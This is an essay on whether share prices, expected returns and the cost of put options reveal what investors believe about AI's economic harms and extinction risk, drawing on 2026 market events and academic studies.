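On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger safety measures and slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other leaders of AI companies backed the call. The following Monday, the S&P 500 fell 0.48% and the Nasdaq composite fell 0.56%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

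Investors again distinguished sharply between companies. During the morning, an index of chipmakers fell by almost 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1% and 2% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). By the close, the technology sector was down 1.67%, but the communication services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta, was up 2.79%.

Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson attributed the split to the difference between companies that pay for data centres and those that supply them. If progress in AI slowed, Alphabet and Microsoft could stop building and collect the profits from what they already had, but their suppliers would lose sales. Suppose a cloud company earns 100 before investment and spends 80 on chips and buildings, leaving 20 for its shareholders. If it cut investment to 40, it would have 60 left, while its suppliers' sales to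 it would halve. This could happen whether or not AI endangered anyone.

Luria doubted that the slowdown would happen, since no laboratory had announced a halt to training. Other news affected the market that day. Oil rose above $105 a barrel, the yield on 30-year government bonds reached 5.38%, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at 88%. ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026) reported four days later that the S&P 500 was still up 11% for the year. The analysts it quoted were mostly concerned that regulation and expensive borrowing would hold back investment in AI.

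Investors may have taken the danger seriously even though share prices fell by only half a percent. If the whole fall reflected a greater chance that AI would make shares worthless, that chance rose by only about half a percentage point. But investors may already have known what these executives believed, since Elon Musk, for example, had been comparing AI with nuclear weapons since 2014. The executives were also proposing a remedy. If investors thought AI was more dangerous than before but expected companies to be more careful, their estimate of the overall risk might not have changed. The fall was also less than half of a typical day's movement, so it could easily have had nothing to do with AI.

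### One-off changes in price

Economists study such reactions more systematically by comparing many companies that differ in their exposure to AI. Some studies measure how prices change when news arrives. Others measure whether exposed companies earn higher returns over a long period, which might reveal a difference in expected returns. These questions are separate because news can change a price immediately without changing the return that later buyers expect.

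The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave researchers an early chance to study how share prices react to AI news. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, summarise a study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who used AI to classify how exposed different work tasks were to the technology, then used these scores to calculate the exposure of each company's workforce. After the release, shares of highly exposed companies had a one-off rise of about 5% relative to those of companies with low exposure. The effect was stronger for companies that owned valuable data.

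The result may be compatible with the 2026 sell-off of exposed companies. Eisfeldt and colleagues measured whether AI could do the work of a company's employees, and found that this differed from AI's effect on the company's products. A company may save on wages if AI can replace its employees, but its revenue is at risk if AI can replace what it sells. Software companies are exposed in both ways, and investors may have given more weight to revenue in 2026 than in 2022.

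Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured companies' exposure to AI by how often managers and analysts used AI-related terms in earnings calls. The terms came from the titles of about 159,000 academic papers. Shares in the most exposed fifth of companies did 1.49% better than shares in the least exposed fifth over the ten trading days after ChatGPT's release, and 1.84% worse over the ten trading days after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023.

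These were again one-off changes. The gain after ChatGPT came mainly from small companies and the loss after Biden's order mainly from large ones, so the prospect of AI regulation seems to have hurt large companies more. The presidential elections of 2016 and 2020 had no clear effect of this kind. The order was meant to make AI safer, and it may have succeeded even though AI companies' shares fell relative to others. Investors would mark down a company that had to pay for safety measures even if everyone else benefited.

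### Differences in returns over longer periods

Borri and colleagues looked for a continuing difference in returns between companies with different exposure to AI. Their data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They combined weekly growth in users, spending and tokens (the small units of text that models process) into one measure. They defined a company's AI exposure as how strongly its share price had moved with this measure over the past 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole market.

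Every week from March 2024 to March 2026, the researchers divided about 3,400 American companies into five groups by exposure and recorded each group's returns over the following week. The most exposed group earned 0.60% a week more than the least exposed, or about 31% a year before compounding. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant after they controlled for the returns on technology and chip shares. The gap was only 0.10% a week in other developed countries, and it was not clearly different from zero in emerging markets.

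This is too large to be a plausible difference in expected returns. Damodaran's estimate of the premium on the entire stock market is 3.7 percentage points a year, about an eighth as large. The least exposed group also earned about 8% a year less than safe government bills. Investors might accept such a loss on shares that served as insurance, but the displacement theory predicts that companies that gain from AI should be the insurance and earn less. More probably, investors were repeatedly surprised by how quickly AI use grew, and kept raising their estimates of the exposed companies' profits. While such surprises continue, the returns they produce look the same as high expected returns.

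Borri and colleagues tested this possibility using the dates of AI model releases. The most exposed companies did 1.7% better than the least exposed over the five days around releases by leading developers, which suggests that investors were learning something new. Leaving out the weeks with such releases reduced the gap to 0.34% a week. Borri and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the gap is not directly tied to AI news surprises. But investors also learn about AI in other weeks, from company earnings or using it themselves, so the remaining gap may also reflect surprises.

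Over two years of data, the gap in returns varied so much from week to week that its true average could be anywhere from about 10% to 53% a year, using the usual 95% margin of error. With that much variation, researchers would need more than a century of data to detect a true difference of 3 percentage points a year. The displacement discount on AI shares in Chen's model is about that size, so the gains of the AI boom could be hiding it completely.

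Shen finds a smaller gap over a longer period, 2009 to 2024. With companies weighted by size, the tenth that discussed AI most earned about 0.96% a month more than the tenth that discussed it least. When companies were weighted equally, the first group earned less. In Shen's interpretation, large companies that already use AI extensively earn a premium because regulation might hurt them, while small companies just starting with AI earn less because their shares gain when the technology advances.

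Shen also tried to measure a continuing difference in returns directly, using a method related to Martin's that estimates expected returns from option prices rather than past returns. Among S&P 500 companies, the most exposed group had an expected return 0.45 to 0.73 percentage points a month higher than the least exposed, or roughly 5 to 9 points a year. However, the method infers a company's expected return from how volatile investors expect its shares to be. AI shares may be volatile because of regulation, but also because nobody knows how profitable AI will be.

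Investors would have to fear regulation a great deal for it alone to explain a premium of that size. Suppose they expected an order like Biden's every year, each cutting the value of exposed companies by 1.84%, and valued a dollar twice as much afterwards. The premium for this risk would be only about 1.8 percentage points a year. Investors might fear much harsher rules, such as a ban on training large models, but they would want a premium only if the rules were likely to arrive when investors were short of money for other reasons, or if the rules themselves made investors poorer.

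In *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023) examined whether companies' shares became riskier as they hired more workers with AI skills. They used about 535 million employment profiles, together with job advertisements, to estimate how many such workers each listed American company had between 2010 and 2018. They measured risk by market beta, the percentage by which a company's shares tend to move when the market moves by 1%. When a company increased its share of AI workers by one standard deviation more than others, its beta rose by 0.05. Investment in robots, other information technology or research had no such effect.

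A higher beta means lasting extra risk, which should raise a company's expected return. But at Damodaran's equity risk premium of 3.7 percentage points, an extra 0.05 of beta adds only about 0.2 points a year. The same companies' shares also began to behave more like growth shares, which have historically earned less than other shares, so their expected return may not have risen.

Companies that invested in AI became more sensitive to the market mainly on its better days and on days with a lot of AI news. Babina and colleagues conclude that AI gave these companies options to expand, which are worth most when the economy is doing well. Wachter and Wachter's model of AI booms involves the same kind of risk, since shares pay off when their owners are already rich. However, Babina and colleagues' data end four years before ChatGPT's release, when few investors were worried about mass unemployment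 or human extinction from AI.

These studies also differ in which companies they count as exposed to AI. Borri and colleagues used their share price measure to calculate an exposure for each occupation, and found that existing measures of which jobs AI can do explained less than 2% of the variation. Exposure was more positive for jobs that involve communicating with people and more negative for analytical jobs. A finding about "AI-exposed companies" in one study may therefore not apply in another.

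### Risks that affect every company

Comparing companies' returns removes any effect that is the same for all of them. Suppose news about AI raises the value of likely winners by 10% and lowers the value of likely losers by 10%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Now suppose the same news also makes investors think AI is 5 percentage points more likely to destroy the whole economy and make all shares worthless. The winners then rise by only 4.5% and the losers fall by 14.5%, but the gap is still 19 points, so a researcher who looked only at the gap would barely notice the added fear of catastrophe.

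*Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) measures the volatility that the shares of major American AI companies have in common, then separates events that affect only the AI industry from those that affect all sectors at once. The AI shocks it identifies include acquisitions, product launches, new versions of existing products, and regulation. These are one-off events, and the method does not estimate expected returns. It is a sensible way to find news about the AI industry, but it deliberately removes risks common to all sectors. If investors suddenly came to fear that AI would wreck the whole economy, every sector would fall together and the method would not count this as an AI shock.

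The broad index reflects risks that companies share, but it also responds to oil prices, interest rates and profits. It was close to its record at the end of February 2026, which could mean either that investors expected no disaster or that they expected both larger profits and a greater chance of losing everything.

The risk of a catastrophe that hit all companies would lower some share prices by a larger percentage than others. In the earlier example, a 1% annual risk of extinction took about 26% off the price of a share whose dividends grow by 4% a year. If the dividends grew by only 1% a year, the price would fall by about 15%. A researcher comparing companies could easily mistake this difference for a sign that investors expected fast-growing companies to lose out to their competitors.

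## Do normal expected returns show that AI's costs will be modest?

Normal expected returns are weak evidence about AI's costs, because shares can offer a normal return at almost any level of expected harm. Share prices are somewhat better evidence, since investors would pay less for companies they expected AI to ruin. But prices reflect only harm that investors foresee and that reaches shareholders, and investors have little incentive to study the worst outcomes.

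### The argument and its premises

Cowen's argument is about what individuals who worry about AI do with their savings. A broader version concerns investors as a group. In The Japan Times in October 2025, Andrews and Farboodi suggested looking at what people with "skin in the game" believe, since nobody can know which prediction about AI will come true. Many well-informed investors have large sums at stake in shares, and anyone who saw a catastrophe coming before the others could profit by selling early. Yet American shares are expensive, and none of the main estimates of their expected return is negative. According to this argument, a catastrophe is therefore unlikely.

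It relies on three premises:

1. Investors have considered how much harm AI might do, and enough of them trade on their conclusions to move prices.
2. Anything that seriously harmed people would also reduce what shareholders receive.
3. If investors did expect such losses, economists could tell from share prices or expected returns.

All three are partly true, but the last is the weakest.

### A normal return with a 5% chance of extinction

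In this invented example, a share costs $100. Over the next year it gains 15% with a probability of 90% and loses half its value with a probability of 5%. There is also a 5% probability that humanity dies out. Counting extinction as a total loss, the expected return is

0.90 × 15% − 0.05 × 50% − 0.05 × 100% = 6%

If humanity survives, the average return is (13.5% − 2.5%)/0.95, or 11.6%. Most shareholders would be pleased with either 13.5% or 11.6%, but a 5% chance of extinction means more than 400 million expected deaths. A positive expected return therefore does not show that expected harm is small.

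The next table varies the chance of extinction while holding fixed how the share would do if humanity survives. In every row, investors require an expected return of 6%, counting extinction as a total loss.

| Chance of extinction | Share price | Expected return | Average return among survivors | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $105.3 | 6% | 6.0% | 0 |
| 5% | $100.0 | 6% | 11.6% | 0.4 billion |
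| 20% | $84.2 | 6% | 32.5% | 1.7 billion |
| 50% | $52.6 | 6% | 112% | 4.2 billion |

The risk of human extinction lowers stock prices, but the expected return is the same whether that risk is zero or 50%. Measuring what investors fear therefore means comparing stock prices with what they would be if AI posed no danger.

Nobody knows that figure accurately enough. The earlier share, with a dividend of 2, expected growth of 4% and a required return of 7%, costs 66.7. A one-off 5% chance of extinction in the near future would lower its price to 63.3. Cutting expected dividend growth from 4% to 3.84% would have the same effect, and analysts disagree about growth by far more than that. Hopes for AI profits could also raise the price enough to hide such a fall.

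Chow, Halperin and Mazlish go further and argue that high prices for the shares of chipmakers or Alphabet can reflect only hopes for AI that does what people want, and contain no information about the risk of AI that doesn't. That is slightly too strong, because even those shares would cost less if investors expected to die soon, but in practice nobody could separate this effect from everything else that moves the price.

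High share prices can reflect fear. In Chen's model, investors pay more for AI shares as a hedge, because AI may make them poorer. Interest rates are easier to interpret in theory, but Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell around the release of new AI models, which in the simplest economic model would mean that investors had become less afraid of extinction.

### What share prices leave out

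Even a perfectly accurate share price reflects only what shareholders will receive, and the omissions are large.

Wages are probably the largest omission. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a different measure, also at a record low, which excludes government and counts some self-employment income.

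Suppose that wages are about half of national income, company profits are a tenth, and AI cuts all wages by 10%. Workers then lose about 5% of national income, which equals half of all profits. If that money goes to the owners of private AI companies, the prices of listed shares need not change.

Many people also own few shares or none. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, so share prices matter more to households than they used to. But the poorer half of households owned only 1.1% of shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The richest 1% owned $28.3 trillion of them in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the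 Top 1%* (2026). On average, a household in the richest 1% owned well over a thousand times as much as one in the poorer half. Most people outside the United States own no American shares either. If AI made people with few or no shares destitute, share prices would fall only to the extent that companies had relied on them as customers or workers.

Some kinds of harm raise profits. If a further 1% of national income moved from wages to profits, workers' pay would fall by about 2%. Profits, again assumed to be 10% of national income, would rise by 10%, and so would share prices if investors kept paying the same multiple of earnings.

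Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reports that the return on capital is high by historical standards while workers' share has fallen. Some researchers think AI is already squeezing pay while pushing up profits and share prices, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001. Workers had received between 60% and 65% of national income from the Second World War until then. Profits can also rise alongside other kinds of harm, as the gains in cybersecurity shares suggest.

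Share prices also leave out benefits to customers. If someone would pay up to $100 for legal advice and an AI service provides it for $20, the customer gains $80 that shareholders do not receive. National accounts do not measure this gain, so its size is uncertain, but it could easily exceed the profits of the companies that sell AI. A fall in share prices, like the fall in software companies' shares in February 2026, is therefore not proof of harm.

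### Would severe harm reach shareholders anyway?

A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that severe harm would hurt companies too. People who lose their jobs buy less, as in the Citrini scenario. A government facing mass unemployment might tax AI companies heavily or take them over. A war or a long power failure would ruin most businesses. Cowen adds on Marginal Revolution that many, perhaps almost all, bad scenarios include periods of great alarm well before everyone dies. Share prices would fall during those periods, so investors who foresaw them would pay less for shares today.

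This reply works well for harms that spread through the whole economy, because high share prices are evidence that investors don't expect AI to cause a deep and lasting slump in the next few years. It works less well for harms that are terrible for people but temporary for companies.

Covid-19 was a harm of that kind. The pandemic killed millions of people, and American shares lost about a third of their value in five weeks. Yet one commenter on Chow and colleagues' 2023 blog post pointed out that someone who had bought the S&P 500 on 20 February 2020, just as the crash began, was up by about 20% three years later. As Cowen would expect, the disaster did affect prices on the way. But a long-term investor who had foreseen everything, including the recovery, would have had little reason to pay much less for shares in advance. (Governments and central banks spent enormous sums to support the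 economy, which they might be unable to do in an AI catastrophe.)

Warnings also matter because they give traders a chance to be paid for being right. Suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and a contract pays $20 if the stock market crashes while people can still spend the money. Ignoring interest and risk aversion, the contract is worth $2 if every catastrophe begins with such a crash, but only 50 cents if one in four does. Even perfectly informed traders would then pay no more than 50 cents, and an economist would infer a 2.5% chance of disaster from the price. Cheap crash insurance is therefore evidence against slow catastrophes, but not against sudden ones.

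### The case that investors would notice

The economist Basil Halperin, who wrote the 2023 post on interest rates with Chow and Mazlish, has made the best-known case that investors would notice transformative AI coming. In an interview with Benzell and Fradkin (*Basil Halperin*), he compared financial markets to a supercomputer that combines knowledge scattered across the economy. He expects better-informed people to have more reason to trade, and so more influence on the price.

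Chow and colleagues estimated how much investors could gain by noticing that long-term real interest rates should have been 3 percentage points higher. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, whose prices fall by roughly 4% on average for each percentage point that interest rates rise. A 3-point rise would therefore cut their value by about 12%, or about $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss comes from bonds with more than ten years to run, so an error in long-term rates alone would be worth about $1 trillion. Chow and colleagues doubt that skilled investors would miss a gain that large.

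They also cite two occasions when share traders seem to have worked out something that no one had announced. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, traders apparently identified the company responsible before any definitive information was public. In 1954, after the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests, the shares of lithium producers rose by 461%. The economist Armen Alchian inferred that the bombs contained lithium, which was then a secret, and his employer suppressed his paper saying so.

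These cases are impressive, but they are easier than AI because somebody already knew the answer, and traders who guessed correctly could expect to profit when the facts came out. No one knows how dangerous AI will be, and the facts may not emerge for decades.

Halperin claims less than the market-level argument requires. He told Benzell and Fradkin that he uses interest rates as a sanity check, mainly on the very shortest forecasts for transformative AI, and bases his own forecasts mostly on other research. He also complained that there was no good long-term prediction market on advanced AI. The best one he knew of was on whether AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030, and bets on that question provide no evidence about whether AI will do harm.

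### The case that they would not

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that traders have no reason to correct prices for that risk. Traders normally act on what they foresee because they expect to profit once others see it too and the price moves. If AI kills everyone, they never get that profit. Today's prices therefore depend on what traders expect other investors to believe in a few years, which may be quite different from what will happen. A comment on Chow and colleagues' appendix about share prices makes a similar point about financial firms: no firm will pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

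Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that it holds only if AI takes over too quickly for investors to react. If danger and economic growth both increased for some years first, interest rates would probably rise and early traders would profit.

They also pointed out that pessimists can gain without waiting for anyone to agree with them. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at zero interest expects to repay only $5. This is correct, but few lenders will make a large unsecured loan for fifteen years, and a small number of worried people borrowing to spend more would hardly affect interest rates.

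Professional traders also tend to have short horizons. One commenter on the 2023 post wrote that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, would use the firm's money for a bet on interest rates that might take years to pay off. A trader who wanted to make such bets would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere. The blogger and former trader Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that many traders at the firm know about AI's potential, but says this potential makes almost no difference over a typical trade.

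Mowshowitz's main objection is that people who trade on their beliefs about AI control hardly any of the money in the bond market, so interest rates don't reflect a considered estimate of what AI will do. Halperin himself thinks of an asset price as roughly an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose investors with 2% of the wealth put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and all the others ignore the possibility. The price then reflects a chance of 0.6%, even if 30% is correct. The minority could move the price more by borrowing to make larger bets, but they have little reason to do so if they expect to die before they are paid.

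Another commenter replied that such ignorance should not last, because traders have a strong incentive to look for important possibilities that others ignore. That answer has held up well for AI's effects on business. When Mowshowitz wrote in early 2023, few investors thought much about AI, but by 2026 news about AI could move the value of whole industries in a day. His objection may still apply to catastrophes, which finance experts left out of their published warnings about AI in October 2026.

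### How quickly investors have noticed other disasters

Covid is the best recent test of how quickly investors recognise an unfamiliar danger, and commenters on Chow and colleagues' post disagree about the result. Some remember reading detailed warnings in late January 2020 and stocking up on supplies in early February, but the Dow Jones index of American shares did not start to crash until 20 February. They think investors did considerably worse than the people around them.

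Others argue that the early warnings were still guesses. In a mid-January forecasting tournament, only one participant thought it more likely than not that the virus would kill over 10,000 people. 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. This changed the mind of one commenter who had thought investors were slow to react. He concluded that they had been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading internationally.

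On either account, investors were only a few weeks behind the people who worried first. That is reassuring about dangers that develop over years, but much less so about an AI system that could become dangerous within weeks, especially since pandemics are a far more familiar disaster.

The 2008 financial crisis is a more worrying precedent. Yudkowsky notes that some traders foresaw it and made fortunes, but did not have enough money to move prices across the whole market before the losses arrived. Traders who foresee an AI catastrophe, unlike those in 2008, might not live to collect their winnings.

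Some investors think prices have become less reliable. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Cliff Asness Believes Markets Are Getting Dumber* (2025) reports the fund manager's view that share prices have become disconnected from companies' true values, partly because of social media and low interest rates. Interest rates are no longer low, so one of these causes is gone. His theory would explain overpriced AI shares as easily as a neglected catastrophe. It is therefore a reason to trust prices less, but it doesn't show in which direction they are wrong.

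### Who underestimated AI?

If investors judge AI about as well as other informed people do, then those people's forecasting records roughly indicate the mistakes investors are likely to make. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

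| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI researchers' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters on the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
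| Most forecasters on GDP and employment | No large effects yet | No large effects yet |

Todd had been more optimistic about the two tests than most forecasters, so the typical error was even larger than the table shows. But he may have overestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

These results weaken the premise that well-informed outsiders reliably judge AI correctly. Superforecasters are good at the broad judgement that investors also need, but they did worse than specialists. Investors may have done better because they have money at stake, but Todd did not score them. Borri and colleagues found persistent gains on AI-exposed shares, which suggests that investors were also repeatedly surprised by how fast AI use grew.

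However, Todd scored forecasts of capabilities and revenue, not of harm. Investors who underestimated revenue failed to predict good news for shareholders. The forecasts closest to social costs, those about GDP and employment, have so far been right. If the harm AI can do depends on its capabilities, people who underestimated the capabilities may also have underestimated the harm or expected it too late. But the table is also consistent with AI becoming extremely capable while most people's lives change slowly.

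The leaders of AI companies, who made some of the most accurate predictions about AI capabilities, also called for slower development in September 2026. Their record is a reason to trust their predictions of how soon more powerful systems will arrive, but it doesn't show that they can predict how much damage those systems will do.

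## Does declining to bet against the market show that people do not fear AI?

People who fear AI but do not bet on a fall in share prices may expect a disaster in which the bet would not pay. Their inaction is good evidence only against fear of a gradual catastrophe in which share prices fall while money is still useful, though Tyler Cowen thinks it shows more than that.

### Cowen's challenge

Cowen has made the argument since at least October 2024. He first aimed it at effective altruists, members of a movement to find how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) lists ten replies he has heard when asking them about shorting the market. He thinks all ten fail. Some are excuses, such as not knowing how to do it. Others cite profits from buying shares in Nvidia, the chipmaker. The more serious replies are that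 nobody knows when the end will come, that it may come too suddenly for anyone to collect, and that money is useless if the world is ending.

Cowen left most of the rebuttals to the reader but gave a few. He told people who ask why they should gamble that, given their views, it would be hedging. He told those who don't know how to do it that an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity should soon be able to explain it. He also recommended repeatedly buying puts with a small percentage of one's wealth.

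In August 2026 Cowen put the argument more fully on Marginal Revolution. He wrote that owning shares is an easy bet, because shareholders can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal risk-adjusted return, whereas short positions reveal a person's beliefs. People who worry about AI can afford such positions, he argued, since $5,000 or $10,000 a year would buy puts that pay out after a large fall, and they could keep the rest of their money in shares. He added that most bad scenarios include a frightening stage when they could sell the puts at a profit. Yet few if any worriers buy them. Cowen concluded that perhaps they sense AI will have significant costs but "really won't be that bad after all".

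He does not advise betting everything on a crash. He is almost as reluctant to be short overall as the investor Victor Niederhoffer, who thought nobody should ever be net short of an asset. Short sellers can go broke even if they are eventually right. If an index rises from 100 to 150 and then falls to 60, someone who sold it short at 100 would eventually make 40, but would first have to survive a loss of 50. Someone who buys puts can lose only the price of the puts.

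### What a put reveals

Cowen's remark about risk-adjusted returns applies equally to puts and shares. A fairly priced put also earns the normal return for its risk, although that return is usually negative, like the −10.7% on insurance in the boom-and-slump example. Someone who is wrong about AI and buys puts therefore gets the usual return for that kind of risk, just as a shareholder does.

Buying puts is more informative than owning shares because puts lose money on average. Shareholders earn a premium whatever they think about AI, so owning shares is weak evidence of their beliefs. People buy puts only if they think a crash is more likely than other investors do, or if they would need the money more than others after a crash.

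But because puts are expensive, not buying them is much weaker evidence about whether someone fears AI than buying them. Suppose 20% of people who greatly fear AI buy puts, and 2% of other people do. If we initially think there is an even chance that someone is afraid, learning that she has bought puts raises it to 91%, while learning that she has not lowers it only to 45%. If 80% of frightened people bought puts, learning that she had not would lower it to 17%. So Cowen's argument depends on whether puts are a good enough purchase that most frightened people would buy them.

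Some long positions are costly too. Someone who puts all her savings into Nvidia takes a lot of idiosyncratic risk, which earns no extra expected return. Cowen mentioned in The Free Press in August 2026 that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, had lost $35 billion in two weeks of July. A large bet on AI companies can therefore reveal a strong belief that AI will be profitable, but the investor may or may not also believe that AI is dangerous. As the blog Strange Loop Canon points out, people who bought Nvidia were not betting on the "deadly" part of their forecast.

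Buying puts isn't clear evidence that someone fears AI's dangers either. In autumn 2026 many investors bought them because they feared AI shares would lose money. The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff* describes investors turning to puts and credit-default swaps (insurance against a borrower's failure to pay) to protect their gains. On 17 November, traders bought puts on the S&P 500 as concern spread beyond technology shares, according to EconoTimes' *VIX Climbs to 27.7 as S&P 500 Options Signal Wider Market Concern* (2026). Someone who thinks AI is overpriced and will disappoint has a better reason to own puts than someone who thinks it will transform the economy and then kill everyone.

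### What the puts cost

An investor could buy a one-year put on $100,000 worth of the S&P 500 that pays if the index ends the year more than 30% down. If the index halves, the put pays $20,000. The prices in the table are calculated with the Black-Scholes formula, the standard way to value options, using an interest rate of 5% and a dividend yield of 1%. The main unknown is how volatile the seller expects the market to be. The last column shows the yearly chance of a 50% fall at which the buyer would break even on average, ignoring interest and the payoffs from other falls.

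| Volatility in the price | Cost of the put | Payoff per dollar spent if the index halves | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | $28 | $720 | 0.1% |
| 20% | $144 | $139 | 0.7% |
| 25% | $484 | $41 | 2.4% |
| 30% | $1,049 | $19 | 5.2% |

*Monday's After-Hours Advancers and Decliners* (Kass, 2026) gives the VIX as 15.85 on 24 August, the month of Cowen's second challenge. But no seller would have offered this put for $28, because puts against very large falls cost far more than the VIX implies, a pattern known as the volatility smile. The two bottom rows are therefore probably nearer to the real price.

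Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will halve the market within the next ten years, or about 1% a year. At a volatility of 20%, each dollar she spends on puts returns $1.39 on average. At 25% it returns 41 cents, and at 30% it returns 19 cents. A person can therefore be quite worried about AI and still think the puts are overpriced.

Cowen can answer that insurance is often worth buying at a loss. If the crash also halved the buyer's consumption and her risk aversion is 2, a dollar afterwards would be worth four times as much to her. She would then weigh the 1% chance of a crash as if it were 4%, which justifies buying the put if it is priced at a volatility of 25%, but not at 30%. Spending $5,000 a year on puts would pay her about $207,000 if the market halved, enough to matter to most households.

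She might not have to wait for the market to halve to make a profit. Suppose she pays $484 for the put, and three months later the index has fallen by 20% and frightened buyers have pushed volatility to 40%. The formula now values the put at about $5,200, almost eleven times what she paid, even though it would pay nothing if the index stayed at that level until the end of the year. Cowen expects worriers to profit this way before the worst happens.

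### Waiting for the right year

People who fear a disaster but don't know when it will strike have to keep paying for protection. Cowen doesn't see this as much of a problem. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that people who expect calamities within ten years, and think the evidence is piling up, should buy some puts even if they are unsure of the timing. He added that they do not need ten-year options.

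He is right, at least for a boom that ends in a crash. If the index doubles from 100 to 200 and then halves, it is back at 100, and a ten-year put bought at the start that pays only if the index falls below 70 is worthless. Someone who buys a new put each year, also set 30% below the index, holds one that pays below 140 when the crash comes, so she collects 40.

Buying one-year puts each year works badly in a slow decline. A market that lost 29% in each of two years would fall by about half in total, but a put that pays only after a 30% fall within a year would pay nothing in either year if the investor held it to expiry. She could buy puts that pay after smaller falls, but they cost more.

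The price also rises just as other people start to worry. Traders Magazine's *Scramble for Downside Hedges Fuels VIX Surge Ahead of MegaCap Earnings* (2026) reported that the VIX rose 5 points in one week to 20 in mid-October, mainly because investors wanted protection against large falls. It reached 27.7 on 17 November. At the end of the month, Traders Magazine's *VIX Falls, but the Options Market Isn't Buying the Rebound* (2026) reported that it had since fallen 12 points, mostly because of a week's rally in share prices. Raising the volatility in the formula from 20% to 30% makes the put seven times as expensive. Worried investors who waited for clear signs of danger would have paid much more, and those who bought early and sold in mid-November could have made a profit without any AI catastrophe.

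Funds that hold VIX futures, which gain when the market becomes more volatile, don't require investors to choose a date, but they usually lose money in calm times because the futures then cost more than the VIX itself. If a fund buys a future at 20 while the VIX is 16, and nothing changes, the future is worth only 16 when it expires and the fund has lost 20%. It then buys another and loses again. The fund VIXM, which holds futures with several months to run, lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years, and the Covid crash in 2020 only took it back to its 2017 level. Someone who bought such a fund expecting trouble in eight years would probably have little left in it by then.

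Buyers also depend on sellers being able to pay. A clearing house guarantees exchange-traded options and requires collateral from sellers, so buyers would almost certainly be paid after an ordinary crash. But a war or a collapse of banks' computer systems might stop payments altogether. If a quarter of the disasters stopped payments, the break-even chance at a volatility of 25% would rise from 2.4% to 3.2%. Payments would also tend to fail in the worst disasters, when survivors would need the money most.

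Strange Loop Canon suggests that a worried investor with a few million dollars could ask a bank to design a contract such as a "Perennial AI Doom Swap", under which she would pay regular premiums and receive a payout if a catastrophe occurred. This would solve the problem of timing, but the contract would be expensive, and the payout would depend on that one bank surviving.

### Worriers who expect a boom

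Tom Chivers objects that shorting shares would lose money in the boom he expects, and would be pointless if AI killed everyone. The invented example below shows why he is right about shorting but has not yet answered Cowen. In it, three investors each have $100,000 for a year. The second buys the $484 put, and the third keeps cash and sells $100,000 of shares short.

| Outcome | Chance | Owns shares | Owns shares and a put | Is short |
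|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares rise by 50% | 80% | $150,000 | $149,274 | $50,000 |
| Shares fall by 50% | 10% | $50,000 | $69,758 | $150,000 |
| Extinction | 10% | No use | No use | No use |

The short seller loses heavily in a boom, which is the most likely outcome. The put buyer gives up only $726 in a boom and is almost $20,000 better off in a crash. Expecting a boom is therefore a good reason not to short the market but a poor reason not to own a put. Chivers's reply works only if a crash that investors survive (the middle row) is very unlikely, so that AI either goes well for shareholders or kills them before they can sell. Cowen thinks most bad scenarios would include such a crash.

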